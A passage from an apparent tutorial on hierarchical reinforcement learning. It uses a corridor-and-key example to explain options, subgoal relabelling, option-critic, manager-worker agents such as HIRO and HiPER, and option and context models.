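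Suppose the caretaker has left the corridor's door unlocked for so long that the key's weight has fallen to 0. The cells alone now determine the agent's estimates, which are 0.48 for −4 and 0.53 for −3. When the door was locked, the key's weight was 0.37, and the agent uses this as its bonus weight. Stopping at −4 with the key is then worth

0.48 − 0 + 0.37 = 0.85

An agent at −3 should take the key, because stopping there without it is worth only the usual 0.53. From the start, the trip to the key takes four steps and is worth 0.9³ × 0.85 = 0.62, but walking through the open door to the goal is worth 0.73. The subtask therefore produces an option that fetches the key when the agent is close to it, but not when the agent is at the start.

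With a bonus weight of 1, stopping with the key is worth 1.48 and fetching it from the start is worth 1.08, so the option now fetches the key. If it begins at the door, it still heads for the goal, because fetching the key from there is worth 0.87 and continuing to the goal is worth 0.90. The bonus weight determines how long a detour the agent will take to reach the feature.

The rest of the estimate stays in the formula because the agent has to continue from wherever the option stops. If there were two identical keys, one beside the door and one far from it, stopping after picking up the key beside the door would have the higher value. A subtask that gave a fixed reward for any key would not reflect this difference.

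The formula also explains why Sutton and colleagues reserve subtasks for features whose weight varies. If the key's weight never changed, its highest value would equal its current value, and the stopping bonus would be zero. When the agent stopped, it would get the estimated value of the state it was in. The subtask would then be the main task with the option to stop early, and solving it would produce no new skill.

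### The penalty field

Sutton and colleagues tested the subtask on a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the other. It loses 1 point for each step it takes in a field between the start and the hallway. The best route goes around the field and reaches the goal in 18 steps, for a return of 0.84 with a discount factor of 0.99. The feature is the hallway cell.

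The agent learned the option from random movements, without having to follow the option while learning it. The main task's weights were all still zero, so the stopping value at the hallway was simply the bonus weight. Sutton and colleagues tried four values:

| Bonus weight | Learned option |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | avoids the field; in the second room, tends towards the goal more than the hallway |
| 1 | goes around the field to the hallway |
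| 10 | behaves in between |
| 100 | takes the shortest path to the hallway, through the field |

The corridor with the puddle shows why a large bonus has this effect. If the agent's weights are all zero and the bonus weight is 1, walking through the puddle is worth −0.9 + 0.9³ = −0.17, and going around it is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48. With a bonus weight of 10, the puddle route is worth 6.39 and the detour 4.78. The penalty is the same, but a delay loses more value when the bonus is larger. The two routes have equal value at a bonus weight of about 3.6. In the gridworld, where discounting is weaker, each step of delay reduces the value of the bonus by about 1%. That is 0.01 points when the bonus weight is 1 but about 1 point when it is 100, as much as the agent loses by taking a step in the field.

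A reward-respecting subtask respects the reward only if its bonus is in proportion to the task's rewards. Setting the bonus weight to the highest weight the feature has had keeps the bonus in proportion, but Sutton and colleagues chose the values in these tests by hand. Planning was much faster with the option learned at a bonus weight of 1 than with a shortest-path option, and it also worked well with the option learned at a weight of 10.

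These experiments tested only simple features. Each cell had its own feature, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else, so attaining a feature meant reaching one particular state. A feature like "has the key" is present in many states, and the agent could attain it regardless of the rest of the state. Sutton and colleagues consider this the main appeal of the idea, but also the least proven part of their work. They chose the hallway features by hand.

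### One network for many subgoals

An agent could learn a separate policy for every subtask. *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network* (2025) does this for a grid task similar to the corridor, with one option for getting the key, one for opening the door and one for reaching the goal. Each option has its own reward and policy. This becomes wasteful with hundreds of features, because the agent has to learn to walk from scratch for each policy.

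A goal-conditioned agent uses one network for all subgoals and gives it the current subgoal g as an additional input. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) defines the corresponding value function as

v(s, g) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s, subgoal g]

where the rewards now depend on g. The policy likewise becomes π(a | s, g). In the corridor, g could be "has the key" or "at +2", and whatever the network learns about walking left helps with every subgoal on that side. The subgoal doesn't have to describe a complete state. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a point in a plane whose subgoal fixes only its x coordinate.

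Training such an agent raises the problem of rare rewards again. If the agent tries to get the key and fails, every step of the episode earns the same reward, and the agent learns nothing about how to succeed. Andrychowicz and colleagues solve this by changing the subgoal after the fact. Suppose the agent tries to get the key but ends up at −3. The episode is a failure for "has the key" but a success for "at −3". The agent stores the same steps again with the new subgoal, recomputes the rewards and learns from them with a method such as Q-learning. This works because the subgoal affects only which actions the agent chooses, not what those actions do.

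*Soft Hindsight Experience Replay* (2020) lists several ways to pick the substitute goal. The agent can use the episode's final state, states from the same episode, or states from anywhere in its training so far. A common choice is a state the agent reached later in the same episode, because this guarantees an example of success.

Relabelling also orders the subgoals from easy to hard. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes how the substitute subgoals are at first ones that random behaviour can reach, then move closer to the intended subgoals as the agent improves. In the corridor, an agent that has learned to reach −3 is one step from the key. It will eventually step into −4 by accident, and can then learn from a real success at "has the key". Relabelling can't supply that example earlier, because it can only substitute something the agent has reached.

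Most of these methods use each step to learn about only one or a few subgoals, but a walk to the key also contains information about reaching −2, leaving the start and every other feature on the list. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) built a network that uses all of this information. It takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of subgoal and action, so one pass through the network updates them all. The idea of learning about every goal from every step goes back to Kaelbling (1993), but repeating each step once for every goal took too much computation for large networks.

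Matthews and colleagues tested their method, LEO, on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. They listed 512 goals, many of them features that an agent might need to achieve something else, such as having a stone pickaxe, having five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. Learning about all 512 at once made training 34% slower than learning about one. Relabelling every step 512 times would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

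Over five random seeds, LEO reached more of the 512 goals than networks that take the goal as an input, but it had no advantage on a simpler version of the game with 136 goals. It did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than the other networks on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute the worse results to LEO not receiving the agent's current goal as an input, so it has to divide its capacity among all the goals.

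They therefore trained a second network that does take the goal as an input, and in one version let the agent act on a weighted average of the two sets of values:

Q(s, a, g) = αQ_all(s, a, g) + (1 − α)Q_one(s, a, g)

Here α is the weight of the first network, not a step size. Suppose the agent has obtained a pickaxe only by accident, while pursuing another goal. The second network has not been trained on any successes for this goal, so its values are close to zero and the first network's rough estimates determine what the agent does. Once the agent has made a few pickaxes on purpose, the second network's more accurate values determine its actions instead. The combination kept LEO's advantage on hard goals without losing performance on easy ones.

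In most goal-conditioned training, the reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal. An agent trained this way to fetch the key would walk through the puddle, like any agent with a shortest-path subtask. Matthews and colleagues allow any reward function to serve as a goal, so a designer could include the puddle's penalty in the reward for "has the key". The designer would then have to decide how large to make the key's reward relative to the penalty, which is the same choice as setting the bonus weight.

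## Learning subgoals and skills together from task reward

Every subtask in the previous section began with a feature, such as "has the key", that a designer or a detector had picked out. An agent can instead start with a few untrained options, or with a network that outputs subgoals, and train them on the task reward together with the rest of the agent. If fetching the key helps earn that reward, training should produce a skill that fetches it, even if no designer or detector has picked out the key.

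### Option-critic

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known agent of this kind. The designer chooses only the number of options. Each option has its own policy and stopping probability β(s), and another policy picks the next option whenever one stops. The agent learns the options by gradient ascent, adjusting each parameter in the direction that raises the expected return. An action inside an option therefore gets credit for its effect on the whole task, not just on a subtask's own reward.

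For the stopping rule, let Q(s, o) be the expected return if option o continues in state s, and V(s) the expected return if the agent picks an option afresh. On entering s, the agent changes the stopping rule's parameters ϑ by

ϑ ← ϑ − α × ∂β(s)/∂ϑ × [Q(s, o) − V(s)]

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes the term in brackets as the advantage of the current option over switching to a new one. The option becomes less likely to stop in s when this advantage is positive and more likely to stop when it is negative.

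Suppose the corridor agent has one option that always steps left and one that always steps right, and it has just taken the key at −4. Switching to the right-hand option is worth 0.48. Continuing left wastes one step against the wall, so it is worth at most 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.43. The bracket is therefore −0.05, so the left-hand option becomes more likely to stop here. Over time, that option becomes "go left until you have the key", although the agent never had a subtask for the key.

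The same formula tends to shorten options. If the agent always picks the best option, V(s) is the value of that option, so the bracket can never be positive. At −2 without the key, continuing left is the best choice and the bracket is zero, so the update doesn't make the option last longer. But whenever an estimation error makes the other option look better, the stopping probability rises. Over many updates, the options shrink towards single actions. This doesn't reduce the agent's return because, as Bacon and colleagues point out, single actions are enough to solve any MDP.

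In the Atari tests, their remedy was to add a margin of 0.01 to the bracket. At −2 the bracket becomes +0.01 and the option continues, while at −4 with the key it is still negative, at −0.04, and the option stops. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a similar margin, the deliberation cost, as the amount by which another option must be better before it replaces the current one. The margin has to suit the size of the rewards. With a margin of 0.1 in the corridor, the stopping probability at −4 would settle at about 42%, and the agent would push against the wall for 1.4 steps on average before turning round.

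Options can also collapse in the opposite way, when one option's policy learns the whole route, going left until the agent has the key and then right. That option never needs to stop, and the agent has no use for the others. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, report that option-critic methods are prone to both failures and need extra terms like the margin to learn several useful options.

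Bacon and colleagues tested their agent in the grid of four rooms. The goal was in a doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the agent learned the first task about as fast as agents with only single actions, and it recovered faster after the move. Its options were most likely to stop near doorways, though nobody had marked doorways as subgoals. On four Atari games, with eight options and the same settings throughout, it beat the original deep Q-network on three. The agent's ability to learn options during a single task without being slower than an agent that had none was notable at the time.

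### Managers and workers

Options in option-critic learn only from the task reward, so they learn nothing until the agent receives some. A manager-worker design instead uses two policies with separate rewards. The manager outputs a subgoal every few steps, and the worker chooses individual actions and gets an intrinsic reward for reaching the subgoal. The manager learns from the task reward which subgoals to set.

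Dayan and Hinton introduced this arrangement in 1993 as feudal reinforcement learning. In their maze, a manager commanded its worker to move to a neighbouring region or search the current one. The worker earned reward for carrying out the command, whether or not the command helped with the task. According to *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Dayan and Hinton advocated hiding the task reward from the lower levels completely. A worker in the corridor could then learn to walk left on command before the agent had ever opened the door.

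FeUdal Networks, or FuN, brought the idea to deep learning. The manager's subgoal is a direction in a latent space, the space of internal representations that the network learns for its inputs. If z is the representation of the state and g the direction, the worker's reward is based on

cos(zₜ₊꜀ − zₜ, g)

which is 1 if the representation moved exactly in the requested direction over c steps and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The worker can produce a shift in some direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and the same direction can be useful in many places. "Left" is a sensible command from most of the corridor, whereas "−1" is useful only from nearby. FuN also keeps the manager's training separate from the worker's. If the worker's errors trained the manager's output directly, that output would become one more internal signal and would no longer mean anything as a subgoal.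 The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a water maze and Atari games as FuN's tests.

A learned space has a drawback early in training, when the representation is still poor and a direction in it means little. Nachum and colleagues avoided this in their 2018 system, HIRO, by stating subgoals in raw observations. The manager outputs a desired change g, such as "four cells to the left". After each step from s to s′, a fixed formula updates what remains of the command, and the worker's reward is the negative distance still to go:

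g′ = s + g − s′

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

If the worker starts at the beginning of the corridor with g = −4, its first step left changes g to g′ = −3 and gives a reward of −3. A second step left changes it to −2 and gives a reward of −2. The worker therefore gets useful feedback from its first step, whether or not the manager's commands make sense yet.

HIRO also reuses old experience, which causes a problem for the manager because the worker keeps changing. Suppose the manager sets a subgoal every two steps. Early in training it outputs −2 at the start, but the untrained worker steps right twice and ends at the locked door. The manager's record now contains "−2 leads to the door", which is no longer true once the worker has learned to reach its subgoals.

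The solution is to relabel the record with a command under which today's worker would have taken the same steps. For each candidate g̃, HIRO computes how far the recorded actions aᵢ are from those the current worker policy μ would choose, and it keeps the candidate with the highest score:

score(g̃) = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

HIRO corrects the manager's record of what its commands do by choosing among ten candidate commands: the original command, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations around that change. In the example, HIRO chooses +2, and the record becomes "+2 leads to the door", which is true. This differs from hindsight relabelling, described in the previous section, which turns a worker's failure into a success at another goal.

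Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant. In Ant Gather it collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze it walks round a U-shaped corridor, and in Ant Push it has to move a block out of the way. In Ant Fall it has to push a block into a chasm and cross over it, so the filled gap is an instrumental goal. The results are for the best policy found in 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs. Ant Gather shows the score and the other tasks show the success rate:

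| Task | HIRO | HIRO with FuN's directional reward | HIRO with three FuN components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 3.02 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Ant Maze | 99% | 16% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| Ant Fall | 66% | 7% | 0% |

FuN's official code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues built its main components into their own system, without its recurrent network. The table is therefore better evidence for using raw observations as subgoals on these tasks than for ranking HIRO against FuN. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress, and no version of option-critic performed reasonably, probably because its options had to learn to walk from the task reward alone.

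Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the harder ones, Ant Push and Ant Fall. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared several methods on a U-shaped ant maze over five runs. Both HIRO's relabelling and hindsight relabelling sped up learning, and HIRO's did better.

HIRO's subgoals in these experiments covered only the positions of the robot's own body, so the manager could not output "the block is in the chasm" as a subgoal. It had to find a movement that pushed the block there as a side effect. Similarly, a corridor manager whose subgoals can only be cells would have to discover that −4 is a useful place to go.

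Director (Hafner et al., 2022) returned to learned representations and made them more reliable by training a model of the environment on images. Every eight steps, its manager picks a short discrete code, which a decoder turns into a target state of the model. The worker gets more reward the more similar the current model state is to this target. The manager learns from the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unusual states. Because the codes come from states the agent has visited, the manager is less likely to set impossible subgoals. Both policies train inside the model instead of the environment, so Director doesn't need HIRO's relabelling.

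### Learning the subtask's reward

Manager-worker systems fix the form of the worker's reward in advance, usually as a distance or a similarity. Veeriah and colleagues (2021) made the reward itself something to learn. In their agent, a network with parameters η defines a reward and a stopping rule for each option. The option's policy, with parameters θ, takes a learning step on that reward. The agent then measures how η affected the task return through this step, and adjusts η:

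θ′ = θ + α ∂J_option(θ, η)/∂θ

η ← η + α′ ∂J_task(θ′)/∂η

J_option is the option's expected return under its own reward, and J_task is the expected return in the main task. Researchers call the second update a meta-gradient because it passes through another learning step.

Suppose the agent is at −3 without the key, and its option steps left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ), which is currently ½. The option's reward for taking the key, η, is currently zero. Suppose also that the agent walks to the goal once it has the key and otherwise gets nothing. With α = 1, raising η by a small amount ε moves θ by 0.25ε. That raises the probability of stepping left by about 0.06ε and the task return by 0.027ε. The meta-gradient is positive, so the reward for the key grows. This is a form of causal test, though the agent doesn't intend it as one, because a reward for pressing the lamp's switch would change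 what the option does but not the task return, and so would not grow.

The method still needs task reward, because the second gradient would be zero if the agent never reached the goal after taking the key. Veeriah and colleagues trained their agent on several tasks at once, in gridworlds and in the first-person environment DeepMind Lab. They then kept the options and trained a manager from scratch on new tasks. The manager learned faster with the discovered options than without them.

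### Subgoals written in text

Language-model agents have revived these designs since 2025. A manager that writes its subgoals in words doesn't need a fixed set of options or a learned space of directions. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both levels. At every turn, the model outputs a subgoal and an action, along with a decision to keep or replace the previous subgoal. For the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", the subgoals might be to find the cup, clean it and put it away. Training depends on whether the task succeeds and doesn't use labels for good subgoals, but the model's earlier training on text also supplies a great deal of knowledge about cups and cabinets.

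HiPER gives each of the three outputs its own credit. It treats all the turns under one subgoal as a single long step, as in the option update in the opening section, and credits the subgoal with what that step achieved. An action gets credit for the improvement it brings while the subgoal is in force. The credit for the decision to keep or switch is

(q − β) × [V_new(s) − V_keep(s, g)]

where q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept the subgoal, and β is the probability it gave to switching. V_new is the expected return with a new subgoal and V_keep the expected return with the current one. This is option-critic's comparison with the sign reversed. If a new subgoal is worth 0.8, the old one 0.6 and β is 0.25, switching gets a credit of 0.15 and keeping gets −0.05.

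Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared it with PPO and with GiGPO, the best earlier method, which gives credit to single turns by comparing attempts that passed through the same state. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These are success rates averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark and model size | PPO | GiGPO | HiPER |
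|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 68.2% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 82.8% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 51.5% | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| WebShop, 7B | 68.7% | 75.2% | 83.3% |

The larger model also passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, where PPO needed about 140.

Part of the gain comes from the output format alone. When Peng and colleagues made the smaller model write subgoals but trained it with the older methods, PPO's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO's from 86.7% to 91.1%. HiPER still leads these versions of PPO and GiGPO by 14.0 and 4.2 points, and hierarchical credit accounts for that difference. On tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, GiGPO with the new format scored 92.9% and HiPER 91.3%, so the format explains the whole gain over GiGPO there. Without training, the format lowered the model's success rate from 8.3%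 to 2.9%.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later reported that HiPER can suffer from the same problem as option-critic. They trained it on Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model, and at the end of training the agent replaced a subgoal that was only one turn old on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. A subgoal that lasts one turn covers only a single action, so it adds little. Peng and colleagues had found no such collapse in their experiments, where the switching rate rose early in training and then levelled off. The difference may come from model size.

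The new method, STAC, leaves HiPER's rewards and value estimates alone and changes only the credit for keeping or switching. It subtracts 0.1 from the normalised credit if the model replaces a subgoal after a single turn, or if it keeps one that has already lasted eight turns or more. The upper limit comes from the benchmarks. An episode has at most 50 turns, and a solved ALFWorld task has 5.6 subgoals on average, which leaves about nine turns for each. Premature switches fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, and subgoals lasted 4.0 and 2.9 turns on average. Success rates at each run's best checkpoint also rose:

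| Benchmark and model | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 17.6% |

These gains are uncertain because each setting had only three runs. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.1-point gain on ALFWorld with Qwen3 runs from 0.2 to 16.0. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the HiPER study, the gain was only 3.9 points. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues switched off HiPER's own penalties on keeping a subgoal for most of these comparisons, and they acknowledge that tuning those penalties might give the same improvement. Forcing subgoals to last is not useful in itself. When they raised STAC's penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, both kinds of bad timing became even rarer, but success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 87.5%.

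### Hierarchy or exploration

An agent with a hierarchy may succeed because it learns better from subgoals or because it explores more widely. A worker that pursues one subgoal for ten steps travels further than an agent that chooses randomly at every step, so it may find more reward. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four ant tasks that HIRO could solve and ordinary agents could not.

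In one experiment, an ordinary agent with no manager and no subgoals learned from a mixture of experience, 70% its own and 30% from a HIRO agent learning the same task. With 3-step updates, the ordinary agent matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse on Ant Maze, whereas HIRO should have stayed ahead if subgoals made learning easier. An ordinary agent that used multi-step updates but learned only from its own experience made almost no progress.

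Nachum and colleagues then removed the hierarchy from exploration too, and tested two replacements. One alternated between an agent trained on the task and an agent trained to reach random places. The other trained five ordinary agents on the task and switched between them at random. Each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, but they failed on different ones. Both usually worked better when they kept the same agent in control for several steps. The evidence is strong that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration.

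Some later work makes a better case for hierarchy, but no experiment settles the question. In HiPER's comparison of output formats, PPO and HiPER wrote the same kinds of subgoals but assigned credit differently, and HiPER led by 14 points. This suggests that two-level credit helps learning directly. However, each agent trained on its own attempts, so a small early lead could have given HiPER better experience later. To rule this out, researchers would have to train an ordinary agent on HiPER's transcripts, as Nachum and colleagues did with HIRO. STAC's gains are even harder to interpret, because longer subgoals change how the agent explores as well as how it learns. The same is true of Wayfarer's advantage over the version that used options only to explore.

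The 2019 study also trained every agent on a single task and did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new ones. Transfer matters because, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, reusing options has to save more effort than discovering them takes. Option-critic recovered faster after the goal moved, and Veeriah and colleagues' options gave a new manager a head start. Both results are evidence that learned skills can be worth keeping.

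## Building a separate model for each subgoal or context

An agent that has learned to fetch the key still can't compare that skill with other plans without trying them all. To compare them in advance, it needs a model that predicts what state it will be in after using the skill and how much reward it will collect along the way.

The agent could build one model of the whole corridor that predicts the next state after every action. It would then have to chain twelve predictions to look ahead from the start to the goal. If each is right 98% of the time, the whole chain is right 78% of the time. A sub-model covers only one option, subgoal or context. With one model for "fetch the key" and one for "walk to the goal", the agent chains only two predictions. If these are just as reliable, the whole chain is right 96% of the time. The agent can also keep a sub-model unchanged when some other part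 of the world changes.

### The two parts of an option model

In the form that Sutton and colleagues use, an option model has a reward part and a state part. For an option o that starts in state s and stops at step K, the reward part is the expected discounted reward until it stops:

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K | S₀ = s]

The state part gives each state s′ a weight, which is the probability that the option stops there, discounted by the time it takes:

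p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ × P(K = k, S_k = s′ | S₀ = s)

The sum runs over all possible durations k. From the start of the corridor, "fetch the key" collects no reward, so its reward part is 0. It always stops on the fourth step at −4 with the key, so that state has a weight of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and every other state has a weight of 0. The weights add up to less than 1 because they include the discount. The agent can multiply this weight by the value of the state where the option stops and add the reward part to get the plan's value of 0.31 without carrying out the plan.

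Models of single actions have the same form, so a planning method such as value iteration can treat actions and options alike.

The weight combines delay and reliability in one number. If a third of the agent's steps fail and leave it where it was, fetching the key takes six steps on average and the weight falls to 0.54. An option that takes exactly four steps but gets the key only 82% of the time has the same weight on that state. The reward part records penalties separately. If the puddle from the earlier example is in cell −2, walking through it has a reward part of −0.9 and a weight of 0.656, while the detour has a reward part of 0 and a weight of 0.43.

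The agent can learn both parts by TD learning. Let x be 1 in states where the agent has the key and 0 elsewhere, and let β be the probability that the option stops in the new state. The agent's prediction n of stopping with the key then changes by

n(Sₜ) ← n(Sₜ) + α[γ(βx(Sₜ₊₁) + (1 − β)n(Sₜ₊₁)) − n(Sₜ)]

With α = 1, the first trip to the key sets n to 0.9 at −3, the second sets it to 0.81 at −2, and the fourth sets it to 0.656 at the start. The agent can learn these values without having reached the goal.

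The agent can learn the model from random steps, as it did the option, by weighting each step by how much more likely the option is to take it than the random walk. The random walk steps left with probability ½ and the option always steps left, so a step left counts double and a step right counts for nothing. The same random walk can therefore train the models of many options. In their two-room grid, Sutton and colleagues trained the models of four single actions and the hallway option on 50,000 random steps. Planning was close to its best after about 20,000 steps. The models kept getting more accurate after that, but this didn't significantly affect planning in that grid.

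### Predicting features instead of states

A model that lists a weight for every possible state soon becomes too large. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million states. Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Expectation Models*, compare three kinds of output:

- a distribution model gives the probability of every possible outcome;
- a sample model generates one possible outcome at a time;
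- an expectation model gives only the average value of each feature.

With twenty features, an expectation model outputs twenty averages, one per feature, and a reward prediction. For an option, the averages include the discount, so the model of "fetch the key" outputs 0.656 for "has the key", 0.656 for "cell −4" and 0 for every other feature.

Averages discard information, but a planner doesn't miss it if its value function is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

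E[γᴷ w·x(S_K)] = w·E[γᴷx(S_K)]

A distribution model gives the left side and an expectation model gives the right, so both lead to the same plan.

To see what the averages leave out, suppose an option searches a cupboard that may contain a red key and a blue key, and ignore discounting. Cupboard A always contains exactly one key, which is equally likely to be red or blue. Cupboard B contains both keys half the time and is empty otherwise. The expectation model outputs 0.5 for each key for both cupboards. If each key has a weight of 0.37, each cupboard seems to be worth 0.37, and a distribution model would give the same answer.

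If both keys open the same door, though, the second adds nothing, and cupboard B is worth only 0.185. The error comes from the value function, which assigns 0.74 to an agent holding two keys. Wan and colleagues point out that a designer can add a feature for the combination. The feature "has both keys" averages 0 for cupboard A and 0.5 for B, so with a weight of −0.37 on it, the model gives 0.37 for A and 0.185 for B. "Linear" is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be as complicated as a neural network can make them.

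It also matters whether the planner uses state values or action values. Suppose each key in cupboard A opens only the door of its own colour, and each door leads to a reward of 1. An agent that looks at the key before choosing a door always gets the reward. But the average outcome is half a red key and half a blue one, so a planner that applies action values to it values each door, and therefore the cupboard, at 0.5. A linear state value gives each key a weight of 1 and the cupboard the correct value of 1. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) shows that, in environments with chance outcomes, a planner that uses expectation models and linear values must update state values rather than action values. It also finds this mistake in a method published in 2010.

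Another error arises if the model is linear, meaning that it predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the current ones. In a two-state example with a single feature, Wan and colleagues found that planning with the best linear model gave the feature a weight of 0.953, while learning from the real data gave 8.89. A flexible non-linear model recovers the correct weight if planning samples states as often as they occur in the data. A linear model did not cause this error in the two-room grid, where every cell had its own feature, but it could in a task where states share features like "has the key".

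### One door, two contexts

All these models assume that what happens next depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose the agent has tried the corridor's door 100 times, succeeding the 30 times it had the key and failing the 70 times it didn't. A model whose only input is the agent's cell predicts a 0.3 chance of getting through, whether or not the agent has the key.

That prediction is wrong every time, and more data won't improve it. A planner using a 0.3 chance per attempt would expect the agent to get through after about three tries, so it would value standing at the door at 0.73 with or without the key. Walking there from the start and pushing would seem to be worth 0.59. Fetching the key, which is really worth 0.31, would seem pointless, so the agent would push against the locked door forever. Two models, one for each context, predict 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the planner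 sends the agent to fetch the key.

A separate model isn't always worthwhile. If the door jammed at random 70% of the time, separate models for attempts with and without the key would both predict about a 0.3 chance of the door opening, and each would have less data to learn from than a single model. Bad predictions are a reason to try splitting a model, but the agent should keep the split only if the new models predict different outcomes and are more accurate on new data.

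An agent can easily split its model by context when it can observe the key. If the caretaker unlocks the door on some days and nothing in the corridor shows which days, the agent has to infer the context from what happens, which is harder.

### Letting models compete

Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent several modules, each with a model and a controller that chooses actions. After every step, module i gets a new weight, its responsibility, based on how well its model predicted the observed outcome yₜ:

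λᵢ(t) = λᵢ(t − 1)ᵐ × P(yₜ | i) / Σⱼ λⱼ(t − 1)ᵐ × P(yₜ | j)

P(yₜ | i) is the probability that model i gave to the outcome. The memory parameter m, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of older evidence. For continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, the weight is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where Eᵢ is a running total of model i's squared errors, with recent errors counting most. The parameter σ sets how strongly the weights favour the best model.

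Suppose the "unlocked" model gives each attempt at the door a 90% chance of success, and the "locked" model gives it 10%. They start with equal weights, and m is 0.8. After one failure, the "locked" model has a weight of 0.90, and after two it has 0.98. If the door starts opening after ten failures, three successes are enough to move most of the weight to the "unlocked" model, compared with eleven without fading.

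The higher a module's weight, the more it influences the agent's actions and the more its model and controller learn from the result. A model that happens to predict unlocked days slightly better therefore learns mostly from those days and comes to specialise in them.

Doya and colleagues tested the agent on a hunting task in a 7 × 7 grid whose edges wrap around. In each trial, the prey moved in one of four diagonal directions, but the agent could observe only the prey's relative position. Each of the four modules came to specialise in one direction, and the agent's average performance over 10 runs approached the theoretical optimum. Ordinary Q-learning did much worse. A modular version that separated contexts by their values instead of their predictions did no better than Q-learning. Doya and colleagues suggest that this is because all four contexts have similar values when the prey is far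 away, while the prey's first move reveals its direction.

They also trained agents to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. Agents with two modules learned fastest. With eight, learning time varied more between runs, but it was still much shorter than for an agent without modules. In another test, an agent with four modules first learned to control one pendulum, which then alternated with a pendulum ten times as long. At first the agent failed with the new pendulum and got worse with the old one, because it was using the same models for both. After about 80 trials of alternation, the modules had split between the two pendulums, and the agent could swing up either one.

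Responsibility has two limitations in the corridor. The designer has to choose the number of modules in advance. The weights also depend only on predictions of the next state, so they wouldn't change if only the reward moved from +4 to −4.

### Adding models and finding boundaries

The agent can instead start with few models and add another when all its existing ones predict badly, as in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006). Suppose the corridor agent has models for locked and unlocked days, and the caretaker installs a revolving door that sends the agent back to the start. Both models are now wrong on every attempt. If the agent tracks each model's error with a running average that moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after every mistake, the averages rise to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent starts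 a new model after the fourth attempt. It keeps the two old models so it can use them again if the caretaker restores the old door.

The threshold is hard to set. At 0.15, the agent would start a new model after a door jammed just once, while at 0.9 it would make eleven wrong predictions before it reacted.

When the state consists of several variables, an agent can also look for where a simple model stops predicting correctly. *Discovering Hierarchy in Reinforcement Learning with HEXQ* (Hengst, 2002) proposed an algorithm that splits a task at these places. HEXQ starts with the variable that changes most often, which in the corridor is the agent's cell. It then looks for regions where this variable alone predicts what happens next. A step left from cell 0 leads to cell −1 whether or not the agent has the key, so one small model covers both cases.

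Apart from reaching the goal, two moves in the corridor don't fit this model. Stepping left at −3 can change the slower variable, "has the key", and the result of stepping right at +2 depends on that variable. HEXQ treats such moves as exits from a region and learns a skill for reaching each one. At the next level, the agent can plan using only these skills and whether it has the key, and ignore individual cells.

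HEXQ can therefore find both the key and the door without any reward, by detecting where transitions behave differently, while betweenness identified neither. But HEXQ needs the key to be a separate variable, and the agent must be able to reach every exit of a region from every entry point. If the variables didn't include the caretaker's decisions, HEXQ would detect an unpredictable move at the door but couldn't identify the cause.

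### Value equivalence

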